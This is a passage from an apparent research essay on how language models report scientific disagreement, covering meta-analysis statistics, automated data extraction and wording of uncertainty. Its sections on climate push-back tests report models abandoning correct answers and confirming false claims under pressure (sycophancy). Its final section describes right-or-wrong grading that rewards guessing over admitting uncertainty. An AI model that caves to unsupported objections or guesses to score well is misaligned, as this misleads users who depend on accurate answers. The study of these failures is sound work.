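In the last column, two of the models got more than half the claims wrong, even though the explanation usually describes the authors' confidence in the same words as the rating. For Gemma and Llama, adding the list of research gaps made the results worse. Honest statements about uncertainty seem to have made the user's argument more persuasive when the authors' overall judgement wasn't there to put them in context. A model that lists the limitations of a literature without an overall conclusion may be easy to sway in the same way.

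These models have at most 32 billion parameters. UNESCO and University College London tested leading models for *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report they presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that the researchers tested up to 33 models on nine sets of climate and environmental questions, and that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. According to *AI gets climate science right* (Global Issues, 2026), the researchers objected to correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then by claiming expertise, and finally with invented evidence. Every model abandoned some of its correct answers.

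About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection. The report's lead author, Leona Verdadero, told reporters that models reverse themselves in eight out of ten cases when a user pushes back, which makes the problem sound much worse. If the fall in accuracy reflects the answers that changed, about a third of the correct answers changed in all, and roughly a quarter changed at the first objection. News accounts also differ on how many models ended up confirming false statements, such as the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, writes that every model did, while Global Issues writes that only some did.

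The UNESCO results and Cheon's are compatible. Cheon's users expressed doubt while asking a question, when the models had no earlier answer to withdraw, whereas the UNESCO researchers repeatedly challenged answers the models had already given. A model that gives up a correct answer to agree with the user is adopting the unsupported view, a tendency researchers call sycophancy, which is a different failure from giving two views equal weight.

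A model should change its conclusion in response to an objection only as far as the evidence in the objection justifies. If the user reports a new trial, the model should pool it with the earlier ones to revise its estimate, but if the user disagrees without offering data, it should keep the estimate it had.

To apply this rule, a model has to judge whether the evidence a user offers is real and relevant, and leading models are less reliable at that than at recalling facts. Heath reports that they were right 88% to 96% of the time on established climate facts, but only 71% to 77% of the time when deciding whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a claim. They did worse still on combinations of evidence. When asked whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects, they averaged 33.8%, which is what guessing would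 give.

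## Getting the numbers out of papers automatically

Calculating Q, I² and τ requires an effect size and a standard error from every study. If no recent review lists them, a model has to collect them from the papers. Several research teams built systems in 2026 that try to do this. The work has seven steps, and a mistake at any of them can change the heterogeneity statistics.

| Step | Typical error | Usual effect on τ and I² |
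|---|---|---|
| Define the question | It covers treatments or patients that really differ | Raises both |
| Find studies | Old or unpublished studies are missing | Makes both less certain, and lowers them if unusual results are missing |
| Select studies | A study of a different question gets in | Raises both |
| Extract results | Wrong time point, wrong group or wrong measure of precision | Usually raises both |
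| Convert to one scale | Points on a questionnaire enter as ratios | Raises both, often to an I² above 90% |
| Link reports | One trial counts as two | Usually lowers both |
| Pool | Several results from one study count as independent | Can go either way, and makes the average look too certain |

Extraction errors mostly raise τ and I² because wrong numbers rarely match the correct ones from other papers. A model that makes many extraction errors will therefore tend to report disagreement that doesn't exist.

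### A standard error in the wrong column

Papers often give each group's average score with a second number in brackets, which they don't always label. That number may be the standard deviation of the patients' scores or the standard error of the average, which is smaller by a factor of √n for a group of n patients.

Suppose the six trials in invented literature B used a symptom scale on which patients' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The benefits are then 6.0, 0, 4.5, 1.5, 5.0 and 1.0 points, each with a standard error of 2.5. With 32 patients per group, the standard error of one group's average is 10/√32, or 1.77. If a model enters 1.77 as the standard deviation for the first trial, the software calculates a standard error of 0.44 for its benefit instead of 2.5 and gives the trial 32 times its proper weight in Q.

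| | Correct entries | First trial misread | All six misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 4.9 | 12.1 | 156 |
| I² | 0% | 59% | 97% |
| τ, in points | 0 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Average benefit | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 95% prediction interval | 0.4 to 5.6 | −3.0 to 10.0 | −3.8 to 9.8 |

Entering one standard error as a standard deviation makes consistent trials look as if they conflict, and six such mistakes make B look very similar to C. Checking only the six benefits would not reveal the problem, because they still match the papers. The mistake is easier to spot with standardized mean differences, because the first trial's effect would become an absurd 3.4. The opposite mistake, entering a standard deviation as a standard error, hides real variation and would give C an I² of zero.

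A program could catch this error in two ways. It could compare standard deviations across trials that used the same scale, since 1.77 stands out among values near 10. It could also check the entry against the paper's p-value. A benefit of 6.0 with a standard error of 2.5 gives a p-value of about 0.02, but a standard error of 0.44 would make it practically zero.

### Choosing the question and the studies

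*AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a question into search terms and eligibility criteria, reads the papers it finds and runs a full random-effects analysis. Its instructions call for broad, permissive criteria, which tend to let in more variation. In the main test, the question was whether messages written by language models persuade people better than messages written by humans. The system included a study of which messages people preferred, which is a different question.

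Nineteen papers met the criteria in that test, but only eight had statistics the system could use. Such losses are unlikely to be random, because authors often give exact figures for significant results and write only "no significant difference" for the rest. Dropping papers without figures can therefore have the same effect as publication bias. Human reviewers face this problem too, but they can ask the authors for the missing figures.

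Automatic extraction also depends on access to the papers. Huang and Lin (2026), in *LUMEN*, used a similar system to repeat five medical reviews. For a review of gallbladder surgery, the system missed nine of the 15 studies in the published version because no PDFs were available for papers from before 2000. If surgeons' results changed over the years, leaving out the early trials would hide some of the variation between studies.

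Models are much better at finding studies than at choosing which ones to include. In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) collected 422 meta-analyses from Nature journals and tested systems on 86 of them, with a library of 140,585 articles to search. The best search method ranked 91.7% of the correct articles in its top 200, but the reports that models wrote from those 200 listed at most 51.2% of the correct articles. When GPT-5.4 received only the correct articles, it still listed just 48.0% of them.

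Some of that loss may come from models that stop listing studies after a dozen or so, rather than from misjudged eligibility. But a version that judged each article separately also rejected about half of the correct ones. If the missing half were a random selection, τ would still be about right on average but less certain. A review of 20 studies would shrink to ten, fewer than the 15 that Mátrai and colleagues want for a prediction interval.

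### Attaching each number to the right result

A paper may report deaths in hospital, at 90 days and at one year, for all patients and for several subgroups. A correctly copied number is useless if it is for the wrong time point or group of patients. In *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, Tan and D'Souza (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL on 52 papers from five fields, without letting the models run code. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of correct records a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct, and runs from 0 to 1.

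| What the model had to extract | F1 |
|---|---|
| Sample size | 0.70 |
| Predictor and outcome, paired | 0.26 |
| The same pair with its statistical method | 0.21 |
| The same with effect size and conditions | 0.00 |

The zero is hard to reconcile with the error analysis, where the models found 45% of the complete records in papers with five or fewer records and 32% in papers with more than 30. The zero and the error analysis probably used different scoring. Either way, the models did much worse when they had to connect several facts.

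In 15.5% of the wrong pairs, the model had swapped predictor and outcome. A correlation is the same in both directions, but the swap can change the meaning of a regression coefficient. Among the wrong records that also included a method or effect size, 21.6% attached a real pair of variables to the wrong analysis. Small errors also made simple totals unreliable. The models correctly counted the studies with more than 100 participants only 20% of the time.

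Later systems do better by defining each result before looking for it. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) specifies the comparison, patients, outcome, time point and type of analysis, and gathers all reports of a trial into one file. When a paper doesn't clearly contain the result, the system leaves it unresolved. It scored an F1 of 86.3% for complete results, only slightly ahead of the general-purpose coding agent Codex at 84.6%. It had a larger lead in grouping reports by study, recovering 88% of the studies compared with 60% for the next best system.

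Xie, Li and colleagues also traced individual mistakes through other systems. In one trial of surgery to remove clots after large strokes, OpenHands, another general-purpose agent, entered deaths in hospital (42 of 178 patients against 44 of 174) instead of deaths at 90 days (68 of 177 against 71 of 171). The risk ratio is 0.93 either way, which makes the error hard to notice. But because there were fewer deaths in hospital, the trial would get only about half its proper weight under the standard formula. In another trial, the system meta-pipe entered 58 events in the treated group instead of 36. That makes the risk ratio 61% too high, whatever the size of the groups, and the mistake carried through to the final report.

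MetaRigor extracted 87% of the results completely and correctly. If errors in different trials are independent, a meta-analysis of six trials would have all six right only about 44% of the time. That error rate may be acceptable for estimating an average, but one wrong entry can dominate τ, as the misread standard error showed.

People make these mistakes too. *AutoForest* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small study in which four clinical experts and four students extracted data for charts from Cochrane reviews, both by hand and with software that used Claude Sonnet 4.5. By hand, the experts matched Cochrane's data 45.8% of the time and the students 36.9%. The software alone matched about 83% of the time, and the experts raised that to 90.2% by correcting it. This took them 30 minutes, compared with 70 by hand. The experts are unlikely to have misread half the numbers,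 so some mismatches were probably defensible choices, such as using a different time point.

### How the errors show up in the statistics

LUMEN's results agreed in direction with published reviews on all 13 outcomes that Huang and Lin could compare. For large, similar trials of a class of heart failure drugs, its effect estimates were within 1% of the published ones. Its I² values differed most from the published ones for antidepressants in older people, therapy for insomnia with depression, and pneumococcal vaccines, where studies measured outcomes in different ways.

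Huang and Lin argue that this divergence arises because human reviewers reshape the data using clinical knowledge, not because the software is at fault. In the published insomnia review, for example, the reviewers reduced heterogeneity by turning sleep scores into a yes-or-no outcome, whether a patient had improved by more than half. That explains some of the divergence, but the extraction method also seems to contribute. In Huang and Lin's own comparison, LUMEN's three-pass extraction found that one class of antidepressants had almost no effect on depression (−0.02) and that the trials disagreed (I² of 51%). When a single model read the papers once, the drugs seemed to work (−0.33) and the trials seemed to agree (I² of 5%).

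In the gallbladder review, a low I² did not mean the pooled result was correct. The single model pooled 17 results on bile duct complications and got an odds ratio of 0.88, with an I² of 0%. The correct ratio was 2.15, so the model made the more dangerous operation look slightly safer.

LUMEN also reported quality of life in heart failure as a hazard ratio of 1.98, with an I² of 99.9%. A hazard ratio compares how quickly events such as deaths occur in two groups, so it can't describe a questionnaire score. The software probably mixed up the scales. Anyone who sees an I² that high should check the units before looking for a clinical explanation.

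AutoSynthesis produced all the usual heterogeneity statistics in about half an hour for $1.50. The table compares its persuasion results with a published meta-analysis. The τ values are rough estimates from the intervals and I², assuming the effects in each analysis were about equally precise.

| | Published review | AutoSynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 7 | 8 |
| Effect sizes | 12 | 20 |
| Average effect | 0.02 | 0.14 |
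| 95% confidence interval | −0.05 to 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.23 |
| I² | 76% | 88% |
| τ, approximate | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Taherinezhad and colleagues call this close agreement because the averages differ by less than 0.20. That tolerance is too generous for an effect near zero, since any average from −0.18 to 0.22 would count as agreement. The review found no clear difference in persuasiveness between language models and people, but AutoSynthesis did. The AutoSynthesis interval may also be too narrow, because an ordinary random-effects model treats the 20 effects as independent although they come from eight studies.

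Its breakdown by topic is more informative than either average. The effect was 0.33 for general persuasion, 0.18 for politics and −0.02 for health. With so few studies, topic is only a possible explanation for the variation, but a model that reported just the average would leave out that possibility.

### Relying on abstracts or an existing review

Most models answer from abstracts, which rarely contain enough numbers to calculate τ. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested how well models from 2025 could write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses. It used meta-analyses whose conclusions an AI model had rated as supportable from the abstracts, so the task was easier than usual. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, with 3.17 out of 5. It scored 2.90 without the abstracts, so it could produce much of the answer from its training or by guessing.

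That makes it more worrying that Gemini's score fell to 1.01 when Ha and colleagues reversed the findings in every abstract, and that the other models did about as badly. It is reasonable for a model to follow the evidence it is given, but these models didn't flag a problem even when the abstracts contradicted what they would otherwise have answered.

The safest approach is to look for an existing systematic review first. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) gave four open models 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026 and let them search the medical literature. The models' average scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.90 out of 1 when they could find the review, but from 0.32 to 0.57 on 40 of the questions with the review hidden. Gumus wrote the marking criteria alone, and physicians are still checking them, but the gap is too large for small changes in marking to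 remove.

### Separating reading from arithmetic

In AutoSynthesis, LUMEN, MetaRigor and AutoForest, language models read the papers and ordinary programs do the pooling. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) argues for this division in general, because reading requires context and judgement, while combining requires the same arithmetic every time and the option of reaching no conclusion. Wu has the model read each source separately and return what the source supports, how reliable the reading is, the reason, and where the evidence came from. A fixed rule then combines these outputs. For trials, the formula that weights each result by its precision is already such a rule.

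Some evidence supports each half of the argument. Tan and D'Souza's models had a higher average F1 when they read one paper at a time (0.35 instead of 0.18 for Qwen3-VL, and 0.28 instead of 0.24 for GPT-5.2). When Xie, Li and colleagues let the model make decisions that a program had made by fixed rules, the system identified 15% of the high-risk ratings for bias, down from 69%.

Wu's own test is less convincing. It used 33 cases from a company's records, not scientific papers. Separate reading raised the share of conclusions that were correct from 65% to 82%, but lowered the share of right answers the system found from 61% to 46%, so overall performance was no better. The main benefit was that each conclusion could be traced to a source. A model that reads one paper at a time also can't detect when two papers describe the same trial, so linking reports has to remain a separate step.

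The choice of fixed rule matters as well. A common one accepts a claim once enough sources support it, and Wu shows that this standard gets weaker as the number of sources grows. Let α be the chance that a source supports the claim if it is true, and β the chance if it is false. If k of n independent sources support it, then

$$\text{log-odds} = \text{prior log-odds} + k\ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta} + (n-k)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}$$

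The last term is negative because each source that could have supported the claim but didn't is evidence against it. In Wu's example, α is 0.9, β is 0.2 and the claim starts with a probability of 20%. That probability rises to 39% if two of three sources support the claim, but falls to 0.1% if two of six do. A rule that requires two supporting sources treats both cases the same.

We can apply the formula to trials like those in B, which have about a 22% chance of showing a significant benefit if the true effect is 0.30 and a 2.5% chance if it is zero.

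| Significant trials | What the count implies |
|---|---|
| 2 of 6 | 32 to 1 in favour of an effect of 0.30 over no effect |
| 2 of 20 | 1.3 to 1 in favour |
| 2 of 40 | 72 to 1 against |

Two significant results out of six are therefore good evidence for the treatment. The evidence rises to 75 to 1 if we use the six estimates and their standard errors instead of the count, so we lose useful information by using only the count, even when we weight it correctly.

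The formula works only if every source could have supported the claim. Wu points out that a passage the software never retrieved is missing data, which is different from a passage that doesn't address the claim. Likewise, a trial that didn't measure pain is no evidence that a drug fails to relieve it.

### Grouping similar studies

Language models may also help explain heterogeneity by judging which studies resemble each other. Panagiotopoulou, Binder and Evrenoglou (2026), in *Learning study similarity to investigate heterogeneity in meta-analysis*, tried this on 58 studies comparing the IQ of children born very early with that of children born at term. They repeatedly showed a GPT-5.4 model the characteristics of one study and asked which of two others was more similar. An algorithm used 1,160 of the answers to map the studies, placing similar ones close together, and divided the map into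 three groups.

Across all 58 studies, τ² was 0.11. It was 0.06 in the most consistent group, and 0.15 and 0.11 in the other two. The most consistent group also had the narrowest prediction interval, and its τ was 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.33 across all studies. Panagiotopoulou and colleagues take this as a sign that the map captured something clinically meaningful.

The evidence for that is weak. The three values of τ² average 0.107, almost the same as the value for all the studies together, whereas ordinary meta-regression had reduced τ² to 0.08. Even a random division of the studies would probably produce one group that looked more consistent than the rest. The model does base similarity on the studies' characteristics, which is an advantage over searching the results for patterns. But a group helps a patient only if someone can say what its studies have in common, so a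 model should name that feature and test it as a moderator.

### When the sources give no usable numbers

When a paper doesn't report a standard error, a model can sometimes calculate it from a confidence interval, or from an estimate and an exact p-value. If papers give only the direction of an effect, the model can count how many report each direction, as McKenzie and Brennan allow, but it can't estimate τ.

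Some entire fields have no statistical results to pool. AutoSynthesis excludes purely theoretical papers, so on a theoretical question it would find nothing or, worse, build an answer from the few papers that happen to contain statistics. The tests in this section don't cover the approach proposed here for such fields.

Some historical questions have numerical answers but no standard errors. Alfred Kroeber estimated in 1939 that about 8 million people lived in the Americas before Columbus, while Henry Dobyns estimated 90 million or more in 1966. Historians work from overlapping records and differ mainly in how many people they think died of disease before anyone counted them, so the standard deviation of their estimates would not be τ. A model should give the range and explain the assumption behind it.

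In qualitative research, different findings often don't conflict. If one set of interviews finds that patients stop taking a drug because of side effects and another finds that they stop because of cost, both may be right about the people interviewed. The number of studies that mention cost doesn't show how many patients it affects, and a study in which nobody was asked about cost is not evidence that cost doesn't matter. Reviewers already judge such findings with a method called GRADE-CERQual, which considers how well researchers conducted the studies, how well the data fit the finding, how much data there is and how relevant it is to the question. A model could use the same four criteria and cite the source of each finding.

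In philosophy and other theoretical fields, a model can report who holds which view and which premise they disagree about. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 59% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that free will is compatible with determinism, 19% thought we have free will but that it is incompatible with determinism, and 11% thought we have no free will. These figures measure disagreement among experts, not heterogeneity, and they don't show who is right. In mathematics, one valid counterexample refutes a conjecture, no matter how many experts believed it.

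## Wording an answer that reports disagreement

A model that has calculated an average, τ and a prediction interval must also explain them to readers who may not know these terms. Scientific organisations faced this problem long before language models, and two of their systems for handling it are now widely used.

### The IPCC's two ratings

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, asks its authors to rate evidence and agreement separately. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and agreement as low, medium or high. Authors combine the two ratings into a level of confidence when they can, but for a finding with limited evidence and low agreement they report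 only the ratings. They use a separate scale when they can estimate a probability.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Several of the rules would suit a language model. Authors may state overwhelming findings as plain fact, which guards against false balance. They must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. If an effect could be positive or negative, they describe the conditions or the evidence for each direction.

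The two ratings, evidence and agreement, don't match the distinction between heterogeneity and expert dispute. Consistency counts towards evidence, and Mastrandrea and colleagues never define agreement. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for a workshop on assessment methods, describes it as agreement "in the literature". That could mean that studies found similar results or that their authors drew similar conclusions. Agreement on the BCG vaccine would be hard to rate, because its results vary greatly but researchers accept that they do. A model should therefore specify whether the results differ or the researchers disagree.

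### GRADE and inconsistency

Medicine's usual system is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness (the studies don't quite match the question), imprecision and publication bias.

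*Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) gives the current rules for inconsistency, defined as unexplained variability in results rather than as I². Reviewers first look at a chart of the studies to see whether the estimates differ importantly and their confidence intervals barely overlap. If so, they compare the estimates with a threshold, either no effect or the smallest effect that matters to patients. They lower the rating only if a substantial share of the estimates lie on each side of the threshold and no credible moderator explains the split. I² plays a minor part because it can be misleadingly high when studies are precise. These rules work well for invented literature D, since its estimates don't differ importantly.

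Whether reviewers lower the rating can depend on the threshold they choose. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of 13 studies of local infiltration analgesia, in which doctors inject painkillers around the joint when they replace a knee. The injections reduced pain by an average of 14 points on a 100-point scale, with an I² of 95%. All but one of the studies found a reduction, so reviewers who ask whether the injections help at all would not lower the rating. Reviewers who ask whether the injections reduce pain by at least 10 points would lower it, because only eight of the 13 studies found a reduction that large.

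A prediction interval would raise doubts even about the first question. Using the published estimates and confidence intervals, we calculate a τ of 8.9 points and a 95% prediction interval from a 34-point reduction to a 6-point increase. But Guyatt and colleagues don't use prediction intervals, and Siemens and colleagues point out that GRADE's 2023 guidance on inconsistency also left them out. Brini and Leung (2026), in *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, instead tell reviewers to focus on the prediction interval when they interpret heterogeneity.

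Murad, Morgan and colleagues tested the idea on 2,516 Cochrane meta-analyses in *Simultaneous evaluation of the imprecision and inconsistency domains of GRADE* (2024). They compared the prediction interval with decision thresholds instead of judging imprecision and inconsistency separately. The new method lowered certainty by the same number of levels as the old one in 59% of cases, by more in 27% and by fewer in 14%. Half of these meta-analyses had seven studies or fewer, and prediction intervals from so few studies are often much too wide or too narrow, so GRADE has some reason for caution. Two of the researchers, Hassan Murad and Reem Mustafa, also helped write *Core GRADE 3*, so the question seems open within GRADE.

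A model that cites a certainty rating should give the reason for it, because the rating alone doesn't explain what is wrong with the evidence. "Moderate certainty" can mean that the trials were small, that they conflicted, or that patients knew which treatment they were getting. Panels that apply GRADE to the same evidence can also reach different conclusions, as *When probiotics guidelines differ* (2026) points out.

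### Putting a prediction interval into a sentence

Siemens and colleagues offer sentences that reviewers can adapt. For the heart failure programmes discussed earlier, they suggest writing that rehabilitation is "expected to be clinically helpful" in about 65.2% of comparable studies, then giving the shares with harmful and trivial effects.

This is much easier to understand than an I². The 65.2% is the share of settings where the average patient should gain at least five points on the questionnaire, but a patient could easily read it as her own chance of benefiting. Within any one setting, some patients will gain more than five points and others nothing. The decimal places are also too precise, since these shares depend on an uncertain τ. A model could instead write: "In about two-thirds of programmes like these, patients should on average improve enough to notice. In most of the others,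 the difference should be small."

### How readers interpret uncertainty

Many scientists worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text containing an estimate, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the estimate, some also saw a range, and others also saw a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows the effects as standardized mean differences relative to the estimate alone.

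| | Numerical range | Vague sentence |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.45 | +1.17 |
| Trust in the number | −0.17 (not significant) | −0.75 |
| Trust in the source | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Everyone read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source. Vague sentences could reduce trust in both the number and its source, across this experiment and a British one. The University of Cambridge reports that a field test on the BBC News website matched the laboratory results. Its researchers advise putting the minimum and maximum in brackets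 after an estimate.

The vague sentence didn't indicate how large the uncertainty was, so the experiments support using specific statements instead of vague ones more strongly than they support using numbers instead of words. "The evidence is mixed" is just as vague, so it may reduce readers' trust in a model without telling them anything useful. Some loss of trust is appropriate, though, if the number is unreliable.

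A range may not show readers how uncertain a number is. In a second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, and readers found the number about equally uncertain each time. If readers treat prediction intervals the same way, the bare intervals for C and D might give them much the same impression. A model should explain what the interval means, for example by adding "from no benefit to a large one".

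Some readers also distrust ranges. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019) describes earlier studies in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence.

Words for probabilities cause different problems. When David Budescu and colleagues asked people to put numbers on the IPCC's terms, the answers differed significantly from the official meanings (*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, 2009). Budescu's research found that printing the number next to the term reduces the misunderstanding, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014).

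Word choice can suggest an expert dispute that doesn't exist. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025), Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues report eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 802 British adults read a forecast about global warming and estimated how many of 100 scientists would agree with it. The forecast had four versions, all describing roughly the same probability.

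| Forecast | Scientists expected to agree |
|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3 °C | 42 |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 |

Readers seem to take "unlikely" as a reply to someone who thinks otherwise. The effect was weak or absent for some other forecasts, such as those that went beyond what readers expected. Still, a model can easily avoid this reading by writing "a small chance (10–33%)" and describing expert opinion in a separate sentence.

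If some experts disagree, readers need to know who they are. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) showed 320 people articles in which a second source disputed an expert's claim. Readers trusted the expert more, and found the claim more believable, when the second source had no relevant expertise.

None of these experiments used prediction intervals or answers from language models. Their ranges described uncertainty about a single number, whereas a prediction interval describes real differences between places, and readers may confuse the two. The advice that follows is therefore partly extrapolation.

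### What a good answer contains

An answer should begin with the average effect, in units the reader understands. For yes-or-no outcomes, Guyatt and colleagues recommend using ratios to check whether results are consistent, because ratios usually vary less between groups of patients, and then calculating the absolute benefit for each group. A treatment that reduces risk by the same ratio in every group prevents far more cases where the risk is high, so a model should report the absolute benefit for the user's own level of risk.

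The model next reports how far the effect varies, then anything that explains the variation. It needs to be strict about explanations. Guyatt and colleagues discuss trials of beta blockers for heart failure, where each additional reduction of five heartbeats per minute went with an 18% lower risk of death. The p-value was 0.006 and the reviewers had planned the analysis in advance, but it was one of 12 they tested. If the tests were independent, at least one would produce a p-value that low by chance about 7% of the time. The comparison was also between trials rather than within them. Guyatt and colleagues rate the finding's credibility as moderate, so a model could write that the benefit "seems to be larger" when heart rate falls further.

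The last two parts are how much publication bias could change the average and whether experts disagree. Few answers need all five. A part belongs in the first few sentences if leaving it out could change what the reader does.

The table below lists the wording we propose based on these findings. Nobody has tested it on readers. More than one row can apply to the same question.

| Finding | Wording |
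|---|---|
| Even the low end of the prediction interval is a worthwhile benefit | "Yes, and by a similar amount wherever researchers have tested it" |
| The average is clearly positive, but the studies are small and show no detectable heterogeneity | "Probably, but the studies are too small to show whether it works better for some people" |
| The average is clearly positive, but the prediction interval includes little or no benefit | "Yes on average, but the benefit ranged from none to large" |
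| Some studies show clear benefit and others clear harm | "It helped in some studies and did harm in others", before any average |
| A credible moderator explains the variation | A separate answer for each group, starting with the user's |
| Reviewers found a possible moderator by searching the results | "It may depend on dose, but nobody has tested that properly" |
| Corrections for publication bias change the conclusion | Both averages, and "the real benefit may be smaller" |
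| Informed researchers disagree | Who disagrees, and about what |
| The evidence is overwhelming and experts agree | A plain statement of fact |
| The sources give no standard errors | "The results differ, but I can't tell how much of that is chance" |

### Answers for the four invented literatures

Few people know what 0.30 standard deviations means. If patients' scores follow a bell curve, about 62 of every 100 treated patients would do better than the average untreated patient, compared with 50 if the treatment did nothing. The answers below use that comparison. They leave out publication bias and expert opinion, since the invented literatures include no information about either.

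| Literature | Model answer | Problem with "the evidence is mixed" |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Yes, modestly. About 62 in 100 treated patients do better than the average untreated patient, compared with 50 in 100 if it had no effect. All six trials found a similar benefit." | It is false |
| B | "Probably. Together, six small trials point to a modest benefit, though it could be tiny or fairly large. Four weren't significant on their own, which is normal for trials this small." | It mistakes small trials for conflicting ones |
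| C | "On average, yes, but it varies a lot. Three large trials found a substantial benefit and three found little or none. Nobody knows why yet, so I can't tell which result would apply to you." | It is true, but leaves out the average benefit and how much the results vary |
| D | "Yes, modestly. About 62 in 100 treated patients do better than the average untreated patient, compared with 50 in 100 if it had no effect. Six very large trials found almost the same benefit." | It treats trivial differences as a conflict |

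A and D get almost the same answer, although I² is 0% for one and 89% for the other. B and C have identical averages and confidence intervals but get different answers.

### A real question

Suppose someone about to have a knee replaced asks whether painkiller injections around the joint will help. The 13 studies in Guyatt and colleagues' example resemble literature C, with a clear average benefit that varies widely. A model could begin like this:

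> Probably. On average, the injections reduced pain by about 14 points out of 100, and 10 points is roughly the smallest difference that matters to patients. But the results ranged from no benefit to more than 30 points, and I haven't found a good explanation for that.

Before adding detail, the model should check for publication bias. The less precise studies tended to find larger benefits, but the strength of that pattern depends on the method. With its usual weights, Egger's test gives a p-value of 0.75, and PET lowers the average benefit to 11 points. One very precise study gets 43% of the weight in that calculation. If the weights also allow for heterogeneity, the p-value is about 0.05 and the corrected benefit is 8 points. A user who wanted more could then read:

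> These figures come from 13 studies published between 2006 and 2016, so there may be newer ones. In about two-thirds of hospitals like those studied, the average patient should get at least 10 points of relief. None of the studies found that the injections made pain worse. Some disappointing results may be missing. Allowing for that gives an average benefit of 8 to 11 points, which patients might barely notice.

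The second answer leaves out the upper end of the prediction interval, an increase in pain of 6 points. No study found harm, so that figure, as with C, comes from assuming a bell-shaped distribution. "The evidence is mixed" would be a poor answer, because 12 of the 13 studies found at least some relief.

### Objections

Many users want a yes or a no, and a paragraph about variation may put them off, so the sample answers start with "yes", "probably" or "on average, yes" and give most of the numbers only if the user asks. But many people will never ask, so the short answer can't leave out every complication. "Yes" would be enough for D, but not for C, where some patients may get no benefit.

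Precise-looking intervals can also make a result seem more certain than it is, particularly when they come from a handful of studies. Models should round intervals heavily, and when there are only a few studies, they should describe the individual results instead of giving an interval, as the answer for C does. Replacing the numbers with a vague phrase would be worse, judging by the experiments on trust.

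The most serious objection is that people can exploit honest statements about disagreement. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product", and such a company would welcome an AI system that stressed every conflict between studies. Someone could also quote the BCG trial that found no protection as proof that the vaccine doesn't work.

A model should still report the variation, because people near the equator need to know that BCG may protect them less. But it should make clear what the disagreement is about. For example, researchers can be sure that smoking causes lung cancer while disagreeing about how much a particular exposure raises the risk. The model can put the settled point first and keep the average and the variation in the same sentence, so that it is harder to quote one without the other. If it mentions dissenters, it should include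 their expertise and any financial interest. A determined campaigner could still misuse such an answer, but "the evidence is mixed" is easier to misuse because it can be quoted against any part of the science.

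## Training and scoring models on reporting disagreement

Instructions alone rarely fixed the failures described so far, so the alternative is to train models to report disagreement better. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a grader scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The model learns whatever behavior scores well, including behavior nobody meant to reward.

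### Why right-or-wrong grading teaches guessing

Most graders give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that "I don't know" can never score higher than a guess under this rule. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this rule. In the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) conclude that such tests reward "unwarranted guessing".

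They suggest stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 90%, the deduction is nine points. A model that is 80% sure would then lose one point on average by answering, so it should decline. A model that is 95% sure would gain half a point on average.

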